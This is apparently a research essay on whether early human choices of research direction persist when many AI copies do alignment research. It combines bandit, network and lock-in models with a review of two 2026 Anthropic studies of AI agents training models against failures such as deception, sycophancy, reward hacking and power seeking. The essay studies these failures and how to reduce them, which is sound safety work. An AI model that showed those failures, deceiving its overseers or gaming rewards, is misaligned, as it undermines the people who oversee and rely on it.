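If a test takes 25 units or less, the company tests every direction, so its early preferences don't matter. Above 25 units, the result depends on which directions it tests. If the four people's shortlist of ten has a 60% chance of including the winner, their judgment raises the chance of success from 25% to 60%. If all ten are detectors because that is what they built in 2026, and the winner is a form of retraining, the chance is zero. The wash-out claim and the selection claim can therefore both be true of the same company, for problems that need different numbers of units per test.

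The example assumes that only one direction works and that a single test shows whether a direction works. If five of the 40 directions work, ten random tests find at least one of them about 78% of the time, and the early choice matters less even though tests still take substantial resources. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) examines halving when a team would accept a good arm that isn't the best.

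Noisy tests have the opposite effect. Halving has to pull every arm at least once in its first round and use the same number of pulls in each later round, so it needs at least n × ⌈log₂ n⌉ pulls. For 40 directions, that is 40 × 6 = 240 pulls. With 1,000 units, the company could run the procedure only if each pull used about 4 units or less, rather than 25. Even then, each direction would get a single noisy pull before half of them were dropped. This problem has its own literature, including *Box Thirding* (2026), which deals with finding the best arm when there are too few samples.

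The model takes the resources needed for each test as given. If AI copies can reduce those resources, the threshold moves, and how far it can move is an empirical question.

### Copies that think alike

Testing every direction also requires someone to propose them all. Anthropic's suggestion that volume can replace taste depends on how different the copies' ideas are, and a simple model shows roughly how much.

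Suppose each copy proposes one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every pair of ideas has correlation ρ, because the copies share the same training and tend to like the same things. One can then write each idea's quality as

quality = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × individual part

The shared part is the same for every copy, so choosing the best idea selects only among the individual parts. Since the shared part also averages out to zero, the expected quality of the best of N ideas is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the copies were independent.

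| Copies | Independent | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 |

With ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies do about as well as 55 independent ones. A hundred copies with ρ = 0.2 nearly match a thousand with ρ = 0.5, so making the copies' ideas more varied can help about as much as using ten times as many copies. Early human choices therefore matter even if labor is free, because people can lower ρ by giving the copies different starting points, as Anthropic did with its nine. Starting all the copies from the same detector software probably raises ρ. The values 0.2 and 0.5 are illustrative, not measured, and only experiments can show whether real agents converge on similar ideas.

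The average also leaves out the risk that the shared part is bad, which adding copies cannot fix. With ρ = 0.5, if the shared part is two standard deviations below average, every idea loses 1.41 and the expected best of a thousand falls from 2.29 to 0.88. Four independent researchers would do better on average, with an expected best of about 1.03.

Correlation does more damage when copies check a result than when they propose ideas. Suppose 100 copies each measure how well a method works, and the errors in any two measurements have correlation ρ. Averaging them is as good as averaging

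N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent measurements. For 100 copies and ρ = 0.5 this is 100 / 50.5, or just under 2. A million copies would give almost exactly 2. With errors that correlated, Leike's many replications would be worth about two independent ones. The bandit results leave this problem out, because Hillel and colleagues assume that every player's samples are independent.

Both calculations assume a normal distribution and the same correlation between every pair. Real ideas may be more uneven, with a few worth far more than the rest. Large numbers of copies would then add more than the table shows, because the gap between the best of a thousand ideas and the best of ten would be wider. The calculation for ideas also assumes that somebody can recognize the best one. If the score used to choose ideas is imperfect, large numbers help less, and the copies may end up selecting ideas that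 the score overrates.

### Steps that have to happen in order

According to the batching results, choosing among directions takes few rounds of feedback. The results don't cover how long a round takes, which depends on a direction's serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

An agenda might need twelve successive week-long training runs, with each run after the first using examples that fooled the previous week's model. It takes twelve weeks whether one copy works on it or five thousand. More chips may shorten each run, but only up to a point, and they don't change the number of runs. If the company has to decide in ten weeks whether to release a model, the agenda will be finished in time only if one of the four people started it at least two weeks ago. Otherwise, no amount of labor will finish it by then, and the company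 will decide without it. An early start on such an agenda therefore keeps its full value, unlike a lead in work that copies can do in parallel.

The company can finish its 12 week-long runs sooner by using more compute. Suppose each run has three possible outcomes, each calling for a different next run. The company could start all three follow-ups at the same time as the first run and keep only the one it needs. That takes 4 runs a week for six weeks, or 24 runs instead of 12. Looking three steps ahead takes 13 runs a week for four weeks, or 52 in total, and doing everything in one week would take 265,720. Modest speedups are therefore feasible, but the compute required rises steeply beyond them. This approach works only if people or AI copies can list the possible follow-ups in advance and no follow-up needs anything the earlier run produces. It can't speed up a sequence in which each run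 continues training the model from the week before.

Some delay comes only from bad scheduling. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in plain halving, every run in a round has to finish before any can advance, so machines sit idle while the slowest run completes. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) describes an asynchronous version that promotes a run as soon as it qualifies. This removes the waiting, but the search still can't finish before the winning run has trained.

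Serial depth also limits the year-in-a-day argument. If the year's progress came from twelve month-long experiments in sequence, the copies would need about a year too, unless they found shorter experiments that answered the same questions. Most real research probably mixes sequential and parallel work. The early start also loses its value if the deadline is far away, because after twelve weeks the late starter has the same results. The argument from serial depth therefore applies only when a decision must be made before the late starter catches up.

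### What the models leave out

In the basic bandit, the list of arms is fixed before the first pull. But researchers can invent new directions, and this may be the main thing that abundant copies do. In the threshold example, suppose copies expand the list from 40 directions to 400, of which ten work. The proportion of good ones is unchanged, and ten random tests at 100 units each find a good one about 23% of the time, slightly less than before. In this model, new ideas help the company only if they are better on average than the old ones, if they reduce the units needed per test, or if someone can tell which are promising without a test. New ideas can also help by being much better than anything on the original list, but a model with one kind of success can't represent that.

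The basic model also assumes that pulling one arm gives the team no information about the others. In research, a result in one direction often does give information about others. If one method of reading activations fails because the AI model doesn't represent the lie at all, several related methods probably fail too, and the company can skip them. Some variants of the bandit allow for this. In the linear bandit, which *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) includes in its analysis, arms share features, so one result changes the estimates for many other arms. If the team knows which directions are related, it can cover them with fewer experiments, which favors the wash-out claim.

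The models also assume that the score measures what the team wants, apart from random noise. More runs reduce the noise but not any systematic error. On the test set of 2,000 lies, which rewards only detectors, extra runs would make the company more confident in a detector even if retraining were better.

Finally, pulling an arm in these models doesn't change its payout rate, whereas a research direction improves as people work on it. By 2028 the detector has better software and people who know how to use it, so an hour or a chip spent there may produce more than one spent on retraining, even if retraining would have been better had it received equal effort. A search that always funds whatever looks best now would then keep funding the detector because the company started with it.

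## Models of research communities and when early choices persist

Unlike the single gambler in a bandit problem, the researchers in a field make their own choices while watching what others do. Philosophers of science and economists have modeled such groups, mostly to explain why a field explores several ideas at once or settles on one too early. In some of these models, early choices persist because sensible researchers all join the approach that looks most promising. In others, they persist because new work tends to go to areas that people have already worked on.

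### Why sensible researchers crowd together

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. In Kitcher's story, only model-building could have found the structure, so the chemists have not found it.

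Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers as

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's ceiling, meaning its chance of success with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly extra researchers help. He assumes that at most one method works, so the chances for the two methods can be added. Suppose there are ten researchers, the ceilings are 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.3.

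| On X-rays | On model-building | Chance that the group succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

If researchers each pick the method more likely to work, they all choose the X-ray method, and the group's chance of success is 14 percentage points lower than under the best split, even though none of them has misjudged the evidence.

With a hundred researchers, putting everyone on X-rays gives 60%, barely more than with ten, because the method is already close to its ceiling. Any split between 20–80 and 80–20 gives about 90%. In Kitcher's formula, splitting is better when the ratio of the two ceilings is below e^(kN), where N is the number of researchers. That threshold is about 20 for ten researchers and more than a trillion for a hundred. Abundant labor therefore makes it more important that somebody works on the unlikely approach, but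 much less important how many do. This holds only if every extra researcher brings extra experiments. If experiment compute is fixed, it is better to read n as the number of runs.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer when a method produces one, so his molecule problem is an outcome-gradable task. On a fuzzy task, the minority could find the right answer and fail to convince anyone.

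### Credit, and whether copies want any

Kitcher's remedy is to assume that researchers care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of it. With all ten on X-rays, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. One who switches to model-building alone has a 7.8% chance. A second switcher also gains, but a third would lose, so the group settles with eight on X-rays and two on model-building. Its chance of success is then 68%, close to the best possible 71%, even though nobody was trying to help the group.

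The first scientist to make a discovery usually gets nearly all the credit. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argues that this rule, which looks unfair to those who come a close second, is a way to distribute resources among research programs. It works especially well where a second success adds little to what society gained from the first, as is typical of discoveries. His *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) is less optimistic and examines ways the rule can fail to direct scientists to the right research.

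Copies of an AI model have no careers, so they have no equivalent of the prize. Training could in principle reward a copy for being first, or for adding something the other copies hadn't, but if each copy is told to pursue the method it rates best, the copies resemble Kitcher's high-minded chemists. Kitcher notes that stubbornness, personal investment and national loyalty can also keep a minority at work on an unpopular idea. Copies of one model lack most of these differences. This is a loss if Muldoon's review of this literature, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), is right that many of the benefits of dividing research come from differences among the researchers.

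On the other hand, a company doesn't need to give its copies an incentive to take up a neglected approach. Kitcher introduces the problem through an imaginary philosopher-monarch who completely controls the scientific workforce, and a company running five thousand copies is in roughly that position. It can tell four hundred of them to work on cross-examination, and they will. The monarch also judges the merits of theories without error, which the company can't do, but the 20–80 and 80–20 splits show that poor judgment may be enough when labor and experiments are plentiful. So the copies' lack of incentive matters less than whether anyone gives the instruction.

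The size of the minority matters more when an approach needs a critical mass. Kitcher considers a second formula, in which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as researchers join. Suppose each method needs 20 researchers to reach its maximum chance of success, and all 100 chemists are working on X-rays, which gives each a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model-building alone would have about a 0.2% chance, so none switches. Ten who switched together would have a 15% chance, or 1.5% each. Large communities therefore get stuck on one method, and Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can move their whole staff at once may get them to switch. Instructing a block of AI copies to switch would have the same effect. Copies that chose their topics one at a time would get stuck as the chemists do if they were competing for the prize, which they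 may not be.

### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

Researchers also influence one another by reporting what they find. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) begins with four medical researchers deciding whether a new treatment is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try the new treatment and the two pessimists stay with the old, whose success rate everyone already knows.

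Suppose the new treatment is better, but both optimists get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that occurs 40% of the time if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. When all four share their results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now tests it, and because work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one, they never learn that it is better. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the strongest optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another trial.

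Zollman simulated larger groups with the same structure. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbors, while in a complete network everyone sees all the results. The cycle converged on the better treatment more often but more slowly. He then tested every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Misleading results reach fewer people in a sparse network, so a few researchers keep collecting the evidence that eventually corrects the others.

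The effect is narrower than it first appeared, so it doesn't by itself show that copies shouldn't share a results forum. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Zollman had made the two treatments nearly identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. For ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage is under two percentage points when the better treatment succeeds 51% of the time, and it is gone at 52.5%. It also shrinks as researchers collect more data per round and as the group grows. A hundred researchers comparing 50% with 50.1% reach the right answer 99.12% of the time in the complete network, taking 20 rounds on average, and 100% of the time in the cycle, taking 1,977.

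Less communication helps when there are few researchers, small batches of data and options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having researchers keep testing both options or requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops one. They also re-examined a variant by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight researchers sometimes try the option they think worse. The researchers did better in a cycle network when they did this 5% of the time, but better with full sharing when they did it 35% of the time. Both differences shrank when the better option was easier to identify.

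The hundred-researcher result is less reassuring about large groups of copies than it seems, because each simulated researcher runs 1,000 trials a round, which gives the group 100,000. If a hundred copies share the 300 training runs of the lying example, they have three runs each. However many copies share those runs, the group is closer to Zollman's four doctors than to the large simulated groups.

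Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 landscape model places researchers on a map instead of in a network. Each point is a research approach, and its height is the payoff, which researchers learn only by exploring (Weisberg, *Division of Cognitive Labor*). In their simulations, researchers who deliberately avoided approaches that others had already tried did better than those who followed earlier work. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson later found errors behind some of the conclusions and argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. The model therefore only weakly supports telling AI copies to avoid each other's ideas, but it is useful for illustrating what such an instruction would do.

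### When new work follows old work

The Pólya urn is the simplest model in which the starting point never loses its influence. An urn contains red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. If each ball represents a finished project, then each new project continues the direction of a past project chosen at random. New effort therefore goes to directions in proportion to past work, regardless of how good the directions are.

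The share of red balls always settles at some value, but that value is random. If the urn starts with a red balls and b blue balls, the long-run share of red follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose average is a / (a + b). If it starts with one ball of each color, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Suppose the company has finished eight detector projects and two retraining projects before the copies start work. The long-run share of detector work averages 80%. It ends up between 70% and 90% a little over half the time, and retraining ends up with the larger share only about 2% of the time. If the company had finished 80 detector projects and 20 retraining projects, the average would be the same, but the typical deviation from it would fall from 12 percentage points to 4. Cross-examination never gets any work, because nobody has done a project on it.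 One muddled paper on it in 2026 would raise its expected share from zero to one in eleven, or 9%, which illustrates Nesov's argument for unfinished agendas.

This distribution depends on the starting counts and not on how fast projects arrive, so adding more copies doesn't change it. If people take fifty years to do a thousand projects and copies take ten days, both reach the same spread of outcomes. The early choice is even more likely to persist if the copies choose simultaneously. Five thousand copies that all look at the same ten projects and pick at random will put almost exactly 80% of their work into detectors, with a typical deviation below one point, and later rounds will barely change that share. The average is also 80% when people choose one after another, but chance can then shift much more of the work to retraining.

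The result is different if effort follows measured quality. Suppose retraining works in 60% of projects and the detector in 50%. The company gives nine projects in ten to whichever direction has the better average so far and picks a direction at random for the tenth. The detector's share then falls to about 5% whether the company started with eight detector projects or none. Without the random tenth, the company could abandon retraining after a few unlucky results, like Zollman's doctors. The measure also has to be fair to both directions, and the test set of 2,000 lies isn't.

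Many real groups probably do something in between, such as building on past successes. In the urn, that means adding a ball only when a project succeeds. Retraining then eventually overtakes the detector, but starting from eight detector balls and two retraining balls, it takes about 30,000 projects to draw level, ignoring luck. If the detector succeeded only 20% of the time, it would take about 60. After 300 training runs, a company's early choice would have lost most of its influence in the second case and little in the first. Under this rule, more AI copies help erase the early choice if they also bring more experiments.

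### Increasing returns and lock-in

In the urn model, a direction's popularity has no effect on its quality. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies, which economists often cite for path dependence, assumes that popularity raises quality. A technology has increasing returns if each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter, as happens with the detector and its software. Arthur's model has two types of adopter, who prefer different technologies and arrive in random order.

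Suppose half the researchers prefer detectors and half prefer retraining. A project is worth 10 points to a researcher who prefers its direction and 8 to one who doesn't, and every earlier project in that direction adds half a point. Once detectors are five projects ahead, even the researchers who prefer retraining do better with detectors, so everyone chooses them from then on. If the directions start level, one of them reaches that lead after 25 projects on average, and which one does depends only on the order in which researchers arrive. If detectors start three projects ahead, everyone ends up choosing them 80% of the time.

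The urn usually leaves both directions with a share of the projects, but in this process one direction eventually gets all the new projects, and it can be the worse one. Suppose detectors start at 50 points and gain 1 with each project, while retraining starts at 30 and gains 3. Twenty projects on detectors bring them to 70, while twenty on retraining would have brought it to 90. But a researcher who then looks only at the next project compares 71 for detectors with 33 for retraining and chooses detectors, and so does the next researcher.

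Abundant AI labor can break this kind of lock-in. Retraining needs only fourteen projects to pass 70. Those projects might take four people most of a year and AI copies an afternoon, if the company has the chips. But someone must still be willing to fund thirteen projects that look worse than the detector. Copies that move to whatever tops the leaderboard won't get through those projects, however many copies there are, while copies instructed to stay on retraining for fourteen projects will. The company could also write one such rule to cover every neglected direction, without knowing in advance which will improve.

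### Copies that share a results forum

A forum that every copy reads corresponds to Zollman's complete network, so the copies should agree quickly. Their starting beliefs fit his model much less well. His researchers begin with independent random opinions, and with ten of them the chance that nobody tries the new treatment in the first round is one in 1,024. If ten copies share a single opinion, drawn in the same way, that chance is one in two. For real copies, it is probably somewhere in between. Restricting access to the forum wouldn't help much, since sparse networks work by preserving differences of opinion that copies may not have.

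Another of Zollman's assumptions is too pessimistic for AI copies. In his model, doctors abandon the new treatment for good because nobody tests it again. A company keeps records and can reopen a direction with one instruction and a few runs. It could retest every abandoned direction each time it gets a better model, which people rarely have time to do.

Whether the urn model or the quality-following model fits better depends on how copies choose their next project, which depends partly on the forum's design. If the forum ranks directions by score, effort will mostly follow measured quality. If it is a long list of write-ups, a copy that reads a sample will see eight reports on detectors for every two on retraining, and may well choose between them in that proportion. A survey of the published literature has the same bias, because directions that people favored have more papers. Most forums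 will show both scores and write-ups, and the models can't predict which a given AI system will follow.

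## Experiments that vary the starting direction given to AI research teams

In models of research communities, whether an early choice lasts depends on how researchers pick their next project. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 give direct evidence on how AI agents choose projects, by comparing teams that got a starting direction with teams that didn't. Vague starting directions made the agents much more successful in the April study, but detailed ideas from human researchers made no measurable difference in the August study.

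### Weak teachers and strong students

Wen and colleagues gave their agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak language model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher uses those labels to train a larger, stronger model. The aim is for the strong model to outperform the weak one, and ideally to do as well as it would have with correct labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for a future AI that knows more than they do.

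In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the student 4 billion. Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered, or PGR, which has the same form as the share of the gap closed in the August study:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

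The ceiling in the PGR is the score the same student reaches after training on correct labels. Chen and colleagues' August score, "safety headroom closed", uses a perfect benchmark score as its ceiling, which is usually harder to reach. A PGR of 0.97 is therefore not equivalent to closing 97% of headroom.

Two members of the April team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Each copy had an isolated workspace and one of the vague hints about where to begin, and all nine shared a forum and a code store.

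The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is weak evidence of what the hints did, because the agents also had far more working time than the two people and could invent new methods. A second team of nine agents that got no hints is a better comparison. According to Anthropic, it reached almost triple the human score, or just under 0.69. So about three-fifths of the improvement over the human score came without hints, and the hints added roughly another 0.28. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the different starting points as critical for success. That is fair if success means closing nearly the whole gap, but the team without hints also beat the people easily.

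The evidence for the hints comes from comparing one team with one other team. The nine agents in a team read the same forum, so when one makes a lucky discovery, the other eight can build on it. Each team is therefore closer to a single observation than to nine. The 0.28 difference is large, but some of it could be luck.

### Entropy collapse

Wen and colleagues also tracked how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (the student learns from its own guesses), data filtering and ensembles (combining several models). At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's ideas:

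H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents working in family i, and the result is in bits. The values for nine agents are as follows.

| How nine agents divide among families | Entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 bits |
| Three families with three agents each | 1.58 bits |
| Seven in one family, one in each of two others | 0.99 bits |
| All in one family | 0 bits |

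The agents without hints soon concentrated on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, and their entropy fell quickly, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. The team with hints avoided it. Copies of one model therefore have similar ideas when nobody gives them different starting directions, as the calculation with correlated ideas assumed. We can't calculate that correlation from the entropy, though, because entropy depends on which families the ideas belong to, not on how good they are.

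Entropy collapse is a plausible reason the team without hints scored lower, but the experiment can't establish that. The measure also depends on how one groups work into families, since two agents that both work on self-training may be doing different things.

The methods the agents found suggest why a team could do fairly well even after its ideas had narrowed. Wen and colleagues describe five in detail, with PGRs of 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. One searches the student's internal activations for a direction that tracks the truth, another models when the teacher is likely to be wrong, and a third changes the order in which the student sees its examples. All five beat the human baseline by a wide margin. Many research directions worked well on this problem but few worked very well, so a narrow search would probably find something useful but could easily miss the best method.

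### Vague hints and detailed plans

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried giving the agents more guidance. They had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, but agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents given vague hints. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, so the collapse had moved to the planning stage. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Other ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted compute that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

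A fixed workflow also hurt performance. In one version, the agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a small test, train in full and analyze the results, in that order. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, these agents rushed into full training anyway. Agents with no prescribed steps tended to check the assumption first with a quick, small experiment.

The third alternative was evolutionary search, in which a program picks earlier ideas by their scores and modifies them. The program can keep the search diverse by giving extra weight to neglected directions. But it uses only the final score, so it can't distinguish a bad idea from a good one whose training run became unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can find the faulty setting, fix it and rerun the method. This partly addresses a weakness of halving methods, which can drop good ideas that start slowly.

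These comparisons come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues say they did not validate them at full scale. The specific ideas came from Claude rather than from experienced people. The question for August was whether specific ideas from experienced people would help.

### Thirty runs with a researcher's idea and thirty without

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people through the data company Surge AI. Each person had at least a year of technical AI safety experience (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten alignment failures in the study. They had up to eight hours to design a training method for one failure, including its training objective and data. AI assistants could help them search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every submission. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures,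 with seven ideas for jailbreaks and one for power seeking.

Each idea then went to a new team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one in the April study. The agents were instructed to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it. They could bring in other ideas at any time, and could abandon the human idea if another approach clearly won after a fair trial. Another 30 teams worked on the same failures and small models with the same set-up, but without a human idea.

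The two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced people. This comparison had 30 teams on each side, so it is stronger evidence than April's comparison of one team with another. For any single failure, however, it had only one to seven teams on each side, so it could miss a benefit that exists for just one failure, such as power seeking.

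This experiment gave all five agents in a team the same idea. It therefore tested whether a good starting point helps, and not whether different starting points help, which was the April question. Chen and colleagues ran a separate test for that on jailbreaks, with three types of team and seven teams of each type:

- The agents got no human idea.
- All five agents shared one human idea.
- Each agent got a different human idea, with the five drawn at random from the seven available.

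Neither kind of guidance helped. Teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues also measured the diversity of the teams' ideas by sorting their anti-jailbreak methods into eight families and calculating the entropy over a moving window of eleven methods. The maximum for eight families is 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams that shared one started at 1.5, but the gap closed within about 20 methods, or roughly four attempts per agent. In the second half of the run, all three types of team were at about 0.4 bits, close to the entropy of a window in which ten of the eleven methods belong to one family (0.44 bits).

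Of the results in the two studies, this one comes closest to directly showing an early choice losing its effect. Different starting ideas led to the same narrow range of methods within a small fraction of the run, and to similar scores. The shared forum may be part of the reason, because every agent could see which method was ahead and copy its code. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test without the forum, so the forum's influence on this convergence is unknown.

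### One draft against a hundred and fifty attempts

Chen and colleagues also implemented each human idea as written, trained the model three times with different random starting values and scored the result. On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it, and longest on jailbreaks, at 14.5 hours.

The human researchers never saw their ideas run, so they couldn't correct them, while the agents tried around 150 methods per failure and counted only the best. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that the best of 150 noisy scores partly reflects luck. The geometric mean also put the human ideas at a disadvantage, because a first draft can easily leave one benchmark unimproved and score zero, as every human idea did on reward hacking and social bias. Only four failures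 had a human idea that scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability, and on those the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

On deception, six human ideas closed 20% of the headroom on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs. But Anthropic's summary of the August study reports that the agents' best method beat the best human one by only 20%, so at least one researcher came fairly close without running any experiments. The participants may also not be the strongest in the field, and researchers at leading AI companies might do better with more time and stronger incentives. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the same paper, aptly describes the human entries as one-shot methods, since the study compares the humans' first drafts with the results of the agents' search.

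The best human idea and the best agent idea for reducing deception were similar. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would if someone asked it plainly, using its own honest answers as the training targets. Both write-ups cite the same two earlier papers, one on making a model's answers consistent and one on reducing sycophancy with templated data. The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had lied. The agent paired true and false statements that were otherwise worded identically, so the model had to learn to respond to whether a statement was true. If agents reach a researcher's basic idea on their own, that would help explain why giving them the idea in advance doesn't help much.

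People's ideas were rated somewhat more original than the agents' ideas. Chen and colleagues asked three Claude models to rate how far each idea departed from published work, on a scale from 1 to 100. The human ideas averaged 45, a sample of typical agent ideas averaged 37, and the agents' winning methods averaged 42. The raters belong to the same model family as the agents, so they may judge originality as the agents would.

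### One method for each failure

For each failure, the agents mostly worked on one kind of method, which varied from one failure to another. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique they took from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant literature on each failure.

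The agents did change course on two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty. They began mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and moved to preference optimization around the middle of the run because it scored better. In these two cases, they were visibly following the scores rather than the literature. It is unclear which they followed on the other eight, because the published method may have been the best one available within the limits, or the agents may never have tested an alternative properly.

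A narrow range of methods did not obviously hold the agents back. Across the ten failures, the diversity of their ideas declined only slightly while scores kept rising, and runs that explored more broadly did not score better. Diversity averaged about half the maximum possible given the seven to ten method families listed for each failure.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. They infer that the early, exploratory part is the productive one. But the best score so far rises quickly at first in almost any search, even one that tries methods at random, so the timing alone can't show that diversity produced the gains. The families are also broad, so counting them misses variety within each one. For example, most of the sycophancy proposals trained a model on its own answers, but 74% of the methods in that run also altered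 the model's activations to produce better answers for it to learn from.

### Filters and bans

Chen and colleagues also changed which methods the agents were allowed to try. In two extra runs, a Claude model with web search judged novelty and rejected any proposal it rated 60 or lower for surprise, defined as how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it. When the judge was used, the winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas had averaged 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking.

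On the benchmarks, the novelty judge raised the sycophancy score from 23% to 34% of headroom closed and left the power-seeking score at 41%. But in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behavior, the novel method for reducing power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one. The novel method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. So a novelty judge can push agents away from their default methods, and this sometimes gives better results, but two runs are too few to show how often.

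In another set of runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the family of methods itself.

| What the agents could use | Best share of headroom closed |
| --- | --- |
| Any training method | 26.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, with any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with any permitted data | 4.5% |

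Self-distillation here means keeping the model close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself. The team in the bottom row proposed the most methods but finished last, so extra attempts did not make up for the banned methods.

A starting idea suggested by humans had no measurable effect when the agents were free to leave it, but a ban on certain methods cut the score by three quarters or more. In the lying example, a written recommendation to build detectors might lose its influence within a day. Giving the copies software that can only build detectors would be more like the ban. The evidence covers one failure, one small model and one run for each restriction, but the difference between the first row and the last two is probably too large to be luck alone.

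### The forum and the literature survey

The literature survey that each August team read covered general safety training, the particular failure, its causes and measurement, and recent work in neighboring areas. Each entry was a short recipe that another agent could follow, and the research agents could add entries during the run.

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy experiment with parts of the set-up removed to see which ones mattered. In the first 150 scored methods, the original set-up closed 23.3% of the headroom. Agents without the forum closed 17.1%. Agents with neither the internet nor the survey closed 20.7%, and agents with the survey but no internet closed 29.4%.

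Each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues say that repeating a condition produces differences larger than the gaps between conditions. Taken at face value, these figures mean that sharing results and reading earlier work both help, and that the survey adds almost nine points. But a team without internet access also scored six points higher than an otherwise identical team with access, which is more likely to be noise. The 11-point gain from the novelty judge on sycophancy could be luck too.

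### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so the contrast between them can't show which difference matters.

| | Wen and colleagues (April) | Chen and colleagues (August) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Seven well-studied alignment failures |
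| Starting direction | A vague hint, different for each agent | A full method from a human researcher |
| Literature survey | None described | The same kind of survey for every team |
| Teams compared | One with hints, one without | 30 with an idea and 30 without, plus 21 on jailbreaks |
| Effect on the score | 0.97 against just under 0.69 | No measurable difference |

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because neither found a benefit from specific ideas. In April's development runs, a pool of detailed ideas made the agents perform worse, and in August a detailed idea from a person did not help them. Only the April study tested vague hints, which helped.

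A vague hint may work better because it gives an agent more methods to try. An agent told to use interpretability tools can fail with one method and try another within its assigned area, so the team stays spread out. An agent given a complete method has less to discover. Once it has tuned that method, its most promising option is often the leading approach on the forum, which the other agents are also moving toward.

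The literature survey may also have served some of the same purpose as the hints in April. Without either, agents start with their first ideas, which tend to be the same across copies of a model. Every August team, with or without a human idea, started with a wide selection of published methods, so the human idea had less to add. But the survey did not keep the August teams diverse. If it replaced the hints, it did so by pointing every agent toward a method that already worked fairly well.

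The quality of existing methods may matter more than anything else in the table. Most published methods for weak-to-strong supervision reached a PGR of only about 0.2, so the agents had to find something better, and a team that searched in one place could miss it. For sycophancy and power seeking, the literature already contained methods worth improving. Diverse starting directions are probably more valuable when nobody yet has a good answer. This would explain both results, but neither study deliberately varied the quality of existing methods.

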